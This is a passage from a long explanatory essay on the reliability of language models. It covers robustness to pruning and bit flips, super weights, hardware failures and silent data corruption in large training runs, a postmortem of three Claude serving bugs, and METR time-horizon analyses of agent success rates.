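Ray preferred evolution because he thought people lacked the imagination to design a mind suited to computers. He imagined intelligent robots of metal and silicon that had never encountered living things. If asked to make a computer from a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, they might think of molecular switches but never of neurons, let alone a body to keep neurons alive. Evolution could produce neurons because it isn't limited by a designer's preconceptions. Ray hoped that "digital naturalists" would search his reserve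 of evolving programs for useful ones, as our ancestors found wheat and chickens in the wild, and that an intelligence very different from ours might appear there.

No such intelligence has appeared, so Ray's doubts about the reach of digital evolution look justified so far. One likely reason training overtook digital evolution is that it gets more out of each test, because it calculates a helpful direction for every weight at once, whereas evolution tries random changes. In a network with $N$ weights, a small step in a random direction, reversed if it makes things worse, brings on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ of the improvement of an equally long step in the best direction. With a billion weights, that is about one forty-thousandth.

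The calculation assumes a target to measure improvement against, such as predicting the next word of a text. Ray wanted programs to evolve without any target set by engineers, and training does not serve that purpose. His doubt about human designers has held up better than his proposed remedy, since nobody designed the weights of a language model or could have written them by hand.

### A thousand lines of code and a billion weights

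People write the program that trains a language model rather than the model's weights, and that program can be short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a post from February 2026, presents 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model without any added libraries. The model has 4,192 weights and invents plausible names after about a minute of training on a laptop. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy wrote a program in 2024 that trains GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, in just over 1,000 lines of C.

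The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up 6 billion bytes, about 150,000 times as much as 1,000 lines of 40 characters. Kurzweil's ratio of the brain to the genome is larger, at a million, but the principle is similar.

The additional information comes from the training text, which millions of people wrote. A language model could therefore be called hand-made. But unlike Lanier's heart and lung teams, those people did not have to agree on a protocol, and a mistake in one document does not make the others useless.

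Both of Karpathy's programs depend on much more code than they contain. The first needs Python and an operating system, and Windows XP alone had 45 million lines. The second also needs CUDA, the chip maker Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Karpathy writes that everything beyond his 200 lines "is just efficiency". That is a fair description of the method, but whether anyone can use it in practice depends on efficiency. The computation needed to train on a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so training that takes a minute with 4,192 weights would take about 250 days with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. GPT-2 was also trained on far more text than a list of names.

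Ray's premise that an intelligent machine needs hundreds of millions of hand-written lines is wrong about the part that makes the machine intelligent, which one person could read in an afternoon. Companies add much more code to prepare the text, to train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, and to serve millions of users, but little of this code contains what the model has learned. Most of the tens of millions of lines in the software underneath already existed for other purposes, and banks and websites were relying on them. A weaker form of the premise is still true, because a language model cannot run without large hand-written programs.

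### Why a network can lose weights

Kurzweil also claimed that learned complexity is not brittle. He described the brain's methods as "holographic", meaning that they spread information throughout a region instead of storing it in one place. The arithmetic of a neural network shows why spreading information makes a system less brittle.

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results:

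$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Suppose the $n$ products are independent, vary around zero and are similar in size. Because positive and negative products partly cancel, their sum is typically $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as one product. Losing one product then changes the sum by $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its usual size, which is about 1.6 percent for a unit with 4,096 inputs. Losing a random share $f$ of the products changes the sum by $\sqrt{f}$ of its usual size, or 10 percent if one product in a hundred disappears.

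Removing the smallest weights does much less damage than removing random ones. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest tenth changes the sum by about 2 percent of its usual size, compared with 32 percent for a random tenth. Removing the smallest half changes it by about 27 percent, compared with 71 percent for a random half.

Later layers add up thousands of such sums, and their errors partly cancel too. At the end, the model often only has to score the right word above all others, so a small change in the scores usually makes no difference. In the school's program, by contrast, no other line makes up for the one that divides by zero.

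All this holds only if the products are similar in size. If one is far larger than the rest, an error in it can make the whole sum wrong.

### Removing weights

Engineers prune models by removing weights, which makes the models smaller and reduces the computing needed to run them. The usual method sets the least useful weights to zero. SparseGPT, a widely used version, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. According to *ROSE* (2026), SparseGPT can safely remove up to 60 percent of the weights from models with at least 100 billion weights, without retraining.

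Other estimates of the limit differ. *MOONSHOT* (2026) reports that significant damage starts at about 50 percent pruning if every layer loses the same share, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that methods without retraining consistently fail much beyond 70 percent. The estimates differ partly because they define damage differently. *CAST* (2025) notes that models pruned without retraining often do worse than the originals on complex language and reasoning, so a model may still write fluently after losing some of its ability to reason.

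A model can lose more of its weights and still work if it is retrained along the way. Engineers remove some weights, train the rest to compensate, and repeat. *Hidden in Plain Sight* cites a method of this kind that kept a model functional with 90 percent of its weights gone. But *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a comparison in which a single cut worked better at low levels of pruning, and gradual cuts overtook it only at about 80 percent.

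*PIP* (2025) measured this decline in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. It removed whole layers, which is cruder than removing individual weights. The table gives the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | Intact | About 12% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
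| 1.3 billion weights | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| 2.7 billion weights | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| 6.7 billion weights | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

The models degrade gracefully, at least at first. None of them stops working at the first cut, although the smallest performs badly by the last. The larger models also hold up better. A cut of about 30 percent makes perplexity almost six times as high in the smallest model but less than three times as high in the largest.

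Pruning is a favourable test for neural networks, though, because engineers choose what to remove. Schulte and colleagues changed ordinary programs at random, so a fair comparison needs random damage to a network's weights.

### Flipping bits at random

Setting a weight to zero usually does little damage because most weights are already close to zero, but a flipped bit can turn a tiny weight into an enormous one. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights, sometimes in a stored weight and sometimes in an intermediate result. They tested the models on 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on the multiple-choice tests and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming.

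Faults in the early blocks did slightly less harm than faults in the last three. Without faults, Phi scored 85.2 percent on a test of school science. It scored between 81.3 and 82.2 percent after faults in any of its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 percent after faults in the last three, where little of the network remained to dilute the error.

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. The models stored numbers in 16 bits, in a form of scientific notation with one bit for the sign, ten for the digits and five for the power of two. Flipping the highest of those five bits multiplies a small weight by $2^{16}$, so 0.01 becomes about 655. On a test of yes-or-no questions, flipping this bit reduced Phi's accuracy from 84 percent to 62.8 percent, while flipping any other bit left it above 80 percent. If every bit is equally likely to flip, this bit alone would lower accuracy by an average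 of 1.3 points. The average loss from random flips at the same stage of the calculation was 1.29 points, so nearly all the damage came from this one bit.

This is Dijkstra's problem of heavy bits again, and engineers can reduce it by changing the notation. In an 8-bit whole number, the heaviest bit shifts a weight by at most half of the format's range. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi to 8-bit arithmetic, which cut the number of possible values from 65,536 to 256. Without faults, the model lost about one point of accuracy, falling from 85.2 to 84.4 percent on the science test and from 84.0 to 82.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions. With faults, the modified model did better than the original, scoring 83.0 instead of 81.8 percent on the science test and 81.7 instead of 79.4 percent on the yes-or-no questions.

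Models can also fail suddenly when many bits flip. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, gradually raised the share of flipped bits and sorted the bad answers by type. In mathematics, the first bad answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As more bits flipped, the models began to mix languages or stop halfway, and at the highest rates they produced nonsense. In programming the change was abrupt, and once more than one bit in a billion had flipped, every bad answer was nonsense.

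A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in a billion amounts to about 112 flipped bits. Error-corrected memory in data centres typically leaves such a model with about one flipped bit at most. But memory inside the chips can exceed one error per billion bits even at normal voltage, according to figures that Wen and colleagues collected.

A model that stores its weights as whole numbers can tolerate far more bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 3 bits in every 10,000 in a small OPT model with 8-bit weights, or roughly 200,000 flips per run. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 runs and stayed close to normal in most of the others. This error rate was 300,000 times the rate at which Wen and colleagues saw programming answers turn to nonsense. The two teams used different models and tests, but the number format probably accounts for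 much of the gap. Someone who can choose which bits to flip can do much more damage, even with far fewer flips.

In some of the 26 collapses, the researchers traced the damage to a single bit.

### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest exception to the rule that no single weight matters much. Setting one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with almost 7 billion weights, cut its average score on a set of standard tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, about what guessing would give. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from under 6 to more than 1,200. Removing 7,000 other very large weights but keeping this one left the average score at 69.2 percent.

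The team called it a super weight. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an input that is already unusually large. The product is so much larger than the others in its sum that spreading gives no protection. Connections that skip over layers carry this huge value through the rest of the network, where it helps keep the scores of common words such as "the" low. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent. When the team restored the huge value but not the weight, the model regained only about 42 percent of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

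Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models by removing between one and six weights from each. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B cut its score from 80 percent to 26 percent on questions with four possible answers. In five newer or different models, they removed the two largest weights of the relevant kind and saw no effect. Their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because a super weight need not be among the largest. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for sudden jumps in the values passing through the network. The five models that showed no effect may have super weights that this test missed.

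Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence that some models lack them. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several such models for the jumps and removed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, after losing three weights. Wesel suggests that training usually forces these models to share work evenly among their experts, which keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3-MoE applied this rule more loosely. He did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs.

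A model that shares work among many parts can still have weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts seriously harms mixture-of-experts models, especially in mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts version of Phi was less affected by faults in its stored weights than the ordinary version, because many faults fell in experts that were not in use. But the component that chooses the experts, which has less than 0.1 percent of the weights, was very sensitive to faults.

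Super weights are a serious objection to Kurzweil's claim in its general form. Training usually spreads learned information over many weights, but it is not guaranteed to, and in Llama-7B it produced a weight as critical as any line in a written program. The failure also differs from the crashes Lanier complained about, because the damaged model keeps running but produces gibberish.

Super weights matter less as a practical danger. A random fault in one of Llama-7B's weights has about one chance in 7 billion of hitting the super weight. Yu and colleagues needed only one short piece of text to search for it, so engineers can find such weights and protect them. The researchers found at most six in any model. Keeping two spare copies of each of the six, as Daniels's landing-gear program did with its critical values, would take 24 bytes.

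## Can the hardware and code under a large model keep running?

A language model can lose many of its weights and still write sensible text, but only while the machines it runs on keep working. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and many weeks. Most companies use graphics processors (GPUs), while Google uses TPUs, chips it designed for the same work.

The usual method is synchronous training, in which all the chips work through the training text in step. Engineers divide the chips into groups, each holding a complete copy of the model. In every step, each group reads a different share of the text and calculates how each weight should change. The groups then add up these results, called gradients, so that every copy makes the same change before the next step. If one chip fails, its group has no gradients to contribute, and all the other groups have to wait. In most systems the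 whole job then restarts from a saved copy of the model.

A synchronous run is therefore a real case of the formula $p^n$, in which the whole works only if every part does.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops. Of the 419 unexpected ones, about 78 percent were due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

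Over 54 days, or 1,296 hours, an unexpected stop came about every 3.1 hours. Stops were this frequent because the run used 16,384 GPUs, not because the chips were bad. At that rate, a single GPU would have caused a stop about once every 50,700 hours, or about six years. With 100,000 equally reliable GPUs, a stop would come about every half hour.

Much smaller runs fail at a similar rate per GPU. At Llama 3's rate, a run on 480 GPUs would stop every four or five days, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble almost every week in a run of that size. Some machines fail more often than others, though. In a run on 63 servers, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) traces more than half of all server removals to three servers.

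### How often to save

Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else the training run needs to continue. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since it was saved.

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too seldom means repeating more work. Suppose a save halts training for a time $S$, failures come on average every $M$, and engineers save every $T$. Saving takes a share $S/T$ of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes a share $T/2M$. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

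$$T \approx \sqrt{2SM}.$$

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long saves halted training at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. On 16,384 GPUs, an ordinary save halted training for about 13 seconds. The paper's own method halted it for 0.02 seconds, because it copies the data to other machines' memory while training continues. The table combines these times with Llama 3's failure rate.

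| Halt per save | Best interval, 16,384 GPUs | Time lost | Best interval, 100,000 GPUs | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 9 minutes | 4.8% | 3.6 minutes | 12% |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% | 8.5 seconds | 0.5% |

The second row is slightly too favorable, because copying in the background also slows training a little. When Wan and colleagues saved after every step, training slowed by up to 0.9 percent.

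The table also leaves out restart time, which Wan and colleagues found was often more than ten minutes at around 10,000 GPUs. With a failure every 3.1 hours, a ten-minute restart takes up another 5 percent of the time, and faster saving cannot reduce that loss.

### Runs of 2025 and 2026

Companies have since reduced these losses at the scale of Llama 3 and somewhat above it. Wan and colleagues report up to 97 percent productive time over a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Their system also handles human error by returning to an earlier version of the engineers' code if a job keeps failing after it has replaced suspect machines. This resolved 12 of the 175 incidents in that run.

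*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, counting eight GPUs to a server, so Meta's machines had become more reliable as well as quicker to restart.

At 100,000 GPUs, the old method was no longer practical. Salpekar and colleagues put failures at one every 18 minutes, compared with the one every half hour that Llama 3's rate implies. A restart took up to ten minutes because so many machines had to reconnect, leaving as little as eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 percent.

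Their remedy was to stop restarting everything. They divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192 and let the other 11 continue when one failed. The repaired group copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes gradients of zero for one step, after which it is level with the rest. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing and regaining a group halted the whole job for about three minutes. If a repair takes ten minutes, then in every 18 minutes all 12 groups work for eight, 11 work for seven, and none work for three:

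$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \tfrac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

This is a projection from one short test. The team checked the effect on the finished model only with 256 GPUs, where repeated failures made training fluctuate but did not noticeably harm the result.

Google had used a similar design in a full production run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several sets of 8,960 TPUs, with hardware interruptions several times an hour. The system dropped the failed part and continued at about 97 percent of full speed, losing tens of seconds each time instead of ten minutes or more. Overall, the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps were repeated while engineers investigated problems with the model, so the chips spent about 89 percent of the time on new work. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU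 v2 to Ironwood*, report 97 percent on a similar measure for the first Gemini model, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

Frequent failures are thus a weak reason to expect machine intelligence to come late. Even at 44 percent, a run takes only 2.3 times as long as it would on perfect machines, and a little over one of Kurzweil's yearly doublings in computing speed would make up for that. But synchronous restarts have a limit. With 600,000 GPUs as reliable as Llama 3's, a failure would come every five minutes, so a job that needed ten minutes to restart would rarely finish restarting before the next failure. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates systems of up to that size in which several groups hold the same share of the data, so the run can continue if one group fails. Nobody has yet reported trying this on so many real chips.

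### Wrong numbers without an alarm

Silent data corruption, a hardware error that changes a result without raising any alarm, is harder to notice than a GPU that stops. Error-correcting memory does not prevent it, because a defective arithmetic circuit can multiply two numbers incorrectly before the result reaches memory.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Tests before installation had caught only a quarter of the faults. About 40 percent appeared roughly a year after installation, apparently because heavy use had worn the circuits. Some of the GPUs made mistakes only in certain operations or with numbers in a certain range.

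The mistakes can also be very rare. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. They traced the fault to a multiplication whose correct result was about $-8.6 \times 10^{20}$. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead.

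In training, a wrong number in one group's gradients spreads to every copy of the model when the gradients are added up. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the result may be a meaningless value that spreads through the calculation, a brief jump in the model's prediction error, or a lasting drift in its weights. A wrong number can also crash the program at a point where the code is correct. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a GPU miscounted how many pieces of text each expert in a mixture-of-experts model would receive, and the program crashed a few lines later because two sizes did not match.

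A jump in the error does not prove that a chip is faulty, either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a recent family of open models, describes such jumps as a recurring problem of training itself. Engineers usually suspect their own code first, and Zheng and colleagues report that they have spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist.

The tolerance that protects a network from small errors makes this search harder. Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by as much as 10 percent. At first, the prediction error differed from a normal run's by less than 5 percent, and the difference then became even harder to see.

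Estimates of how often corruption happens are fairly close to each other:

- Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which is one every nine days.
- Google expected it to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models.
- Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which is one every eight days for 10,000 GPUs.

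The two earlier figures are probably too low because they count only the cases that people caught, and most of the 18 incidents set off none of the usual alarms in the training software.

Ordinary hardware tests are a poor way to find the chips responsible. Zheng and colleagues found that these tests missed over 60 percent of the defective GPUs, although Wan and colleagues, at the same company, report that Nvidia's own tool catches 70 percent. Both teams prefer to repeat the training steps that went wrong. Engineers must first make training exactly repeatable, including the order in which the chips add numbers, because rounding makes $(a+b)+c$ differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Any remaining difference between two runs on the same data then points to a hardware fault.

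Wan and colleagues can find one bad machine among 24 in two rounds. They split the machines into six groups of four, repeat the training in each group and note which group goes wrong. Then they form six new groups, separating all the machines that were together before, and repeat the training. The bad machine is the only one in both groups that went wrong. Like the method of von Neumann's technicians, this works only if there is a single fault, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

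Google checked for corruption during the Gemini 2.5 run by immediately repeating any step with suspicious measurements. The system repeated about 0.25 percent of all steps, and 6 percent of the repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. It identified a faulty chip within minutes instead of hours, but it would have missed a small error that left the measurements looking normal. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, catches such errors by doing every operation twice, partly in time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, with an overhead of 3 to 14 percent. The more selective checks of Lei and colleagues add 0.86 percent, and after they were in place, other methods found only one more case.

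People still do some of this work. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, automatic systems handled most failures well, but 37 interruptions involved corrupted or meaningless numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Software bugs can also lower a model's quality after training, while people are using it. In August and early September 2025, three bugs did this to Claude, Anthropic's language model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains them in unusual detail.

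The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. An affected user's next request was likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

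The second bug came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely fit, so an answer to an English question might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious mistake.

The third was a fault in a compiler. Claude writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing at random among the more likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those words quickly, but the compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. In December 2024, engineers noticed a related error and added a workaround. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the deeper compiler fault it had been hiding. Lanier had warned of this kind of trouble where new code meets old code.

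None of these bugs stopped the service, so a count of crashes would have missed them, as it would have missed the MCAS failures.

Users noticed the problems first, but their complaints in early August looked like ordinary ones. Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It reversed the faulty setting on 2 September. On 4 September it began correcting the routing and removed the code that had exposed the compiler fault from one model. It removed that code from another model on 12 September, after more complaints.

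Anthropic had tested its changes and tried them on small groups first, as good practice requires. But the tests did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small effects are also hard to measure. If a model normally gets 80 percent of test questions right and a bug halves that score on 0.8 percent of requests, the overall score falls by 0.32 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Reducing that variation to 0.16 points, half the size of the drop, would take more than 60,000 questions.

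The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different kinds of chips, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Zheng and colleagues had the same trouble with two of their faulty GPUs, which made fewer mistakes when closely monitored.

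Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one. It also developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live system, where they could catch a routing error. But it asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

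## Do models that never crash still fail unpredictably?

Anthropic's users could report only the bad answers they noticed. A language model also makes mistakes when the hardware and software it runs on work correctly, and its wrong answers are usually worded as fluently as its right ones.

This lets critics make the objection without relying on crashes. The school's program fails every time a class is empty, so a programmer can reproduce the failure and fix it. But a model may answer a question correctly today, get it wrong tomorrow, and change its answer again if someone rewords the question. If users cannot tell when it will fail, they cannot trust it with work that has to be right, however good its best answers are. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls reliability the key problem with generative AI.

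### Asking the same question again

Humanity's First Exam tests for this weakness. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it measures whether models correctly answer everyday questions, and slight variations of them, every time rather than just once.

If a model answers every question correctly on 99 percent of tries, with errors that fall at random, it will get a given question right ten times in a row only about 90 percent of the time. If it instead always failed the same one question in a hundred and got the rest right, its score would stay at 99 percent however many times the questions were repeated.

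The test has 544 elementary questions with text or images, covering 20 basic abilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports significant progress on the test over six months, but it also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

On some tests, models score about the same each time they are run. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model five times on an exam about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. A model's total score varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs. But individual answers can change even when the total barely does, because random errors on a long exam largely cancel out.

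Rewording a request can affect a model's results more than repeating it. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe an alien creature and scores the description's novelty from 0 to 10. Changing the wording shifted a model's score by a median of 1.21 points and changed some of the rankings. This shows sensitivity to wording but is little evidence about mistakes, because a different alien is not a wrong answer.

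People are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers' marks for identical exam papers differed by dozens of points. In a British clinical exam for doctors, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a more recent study, 28 people graded programming work with the same marking guide and hardly agreed, and they were inconsistent even when they regraded the same work.

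*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on everyday reasoning, with questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces it and then turns right. When the researchers repeated the questions people had got wrong, the second answers matched the first only moderately well. For simulated surveys, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) counts it as a departure from human behaviour if a model repeats its answers more often than people do.

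These comparisons help the case for models on tasks that call for judgement, such as marking essays, but not when a model misreads something people find easy to read, such as a neon sign.

Consistency is also only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton take a broader definition from safety-critical engineering. Besides consistency, it covers whether an agent's performance declines gradually rather than abruptly when conditions change, whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They argue that each needs its own test, because a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable.

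A model's ability to recognise its likely failures matters most to its users. Suppose one model gets 90 answers in 100 right and flags the other ten as doubtful, while another gets 95 right but flags nothing. A user who needs every answer to be right has to check ten answers from the first model and all 100 from the second, even though the second makes half as many mistakes.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so even a low failure rate can be unacceptable.

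### How errors add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each step has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $0.99^n$. This falls to 50 percent after 69 steps, 25 percent after 138, and about one in a thousand after 690. The same calculation applies to a program in which every part must work.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. To test those assumptions, researchers need success rates for tasks of different lengths, which they get mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

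METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

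GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. By May 2026, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50 percent horizon was about 16 hours, according to Marcus, and its 80 percent horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80 percent horizon had grown almost tenfold in nine months.

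These figures are rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out three months before METR added Mythos, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming.

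### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a person. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of $h$, and the 99 percent horizon about 1/69 of $h$.

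A constant risk of failure would give GPT-5 an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure is 25 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant risk implies.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve for the chance of success, $2^{-(t/h)^k}$, where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. If $k$ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, the risk seems to fall as a task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, around 0.6 for most of them, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this as evidence against his own hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table applies these values to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

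| Value of $k$ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.6 (most AI models) | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 45 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

The last column shows how much a 99 percent horizon depends on the choice of curve, but its values should not be taken literally, since METR has no tasks that take people half a second. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it predicts a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Marcus is therefore right that a 50 percent horizon cannot show whether an agent is dependable. METR could measure the 99 percent horizon directly, but it would need many more very short tasks.

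*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot even establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will complete 72 percent of one-hour tasks, 56 percent of two-hour tasks, 25 percent of ten-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of twenty-hour tasks. The agent seems more likely to fail in the first hour than in later ones, although the risk is constant within every task, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

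Repeated runs show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, a model is just as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises as the task goes on, the model is more likely to succeed at both short runs than at the long one.

Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no model whose risk clearly fell. For the five strongest models in the older set, the risk appeared to rise. In the newer set, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test treats a long task as a short one that goes on for longer, which the data cannot confirm. A rising risk could mean that an agent's errors build on each other, or that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them.

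The repeated runs also show that failures are less random than a 50 percent success rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. Someone who has seen an agent handle similar tasks may therefore be able to predict many of its failures.

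Experience inside AI companies also suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring model training but only 25 percent of jobs writing code to run models for users, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

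Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's data are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to a task, while specialists may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the projections three or four times higher. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

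### Do agents notice their own mistakes?

An agent that repairs its errors can get much further than the simple calculation implies. If it makes a harmful mistake in 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes in time, its half-life increases from 69 steps to about 690.

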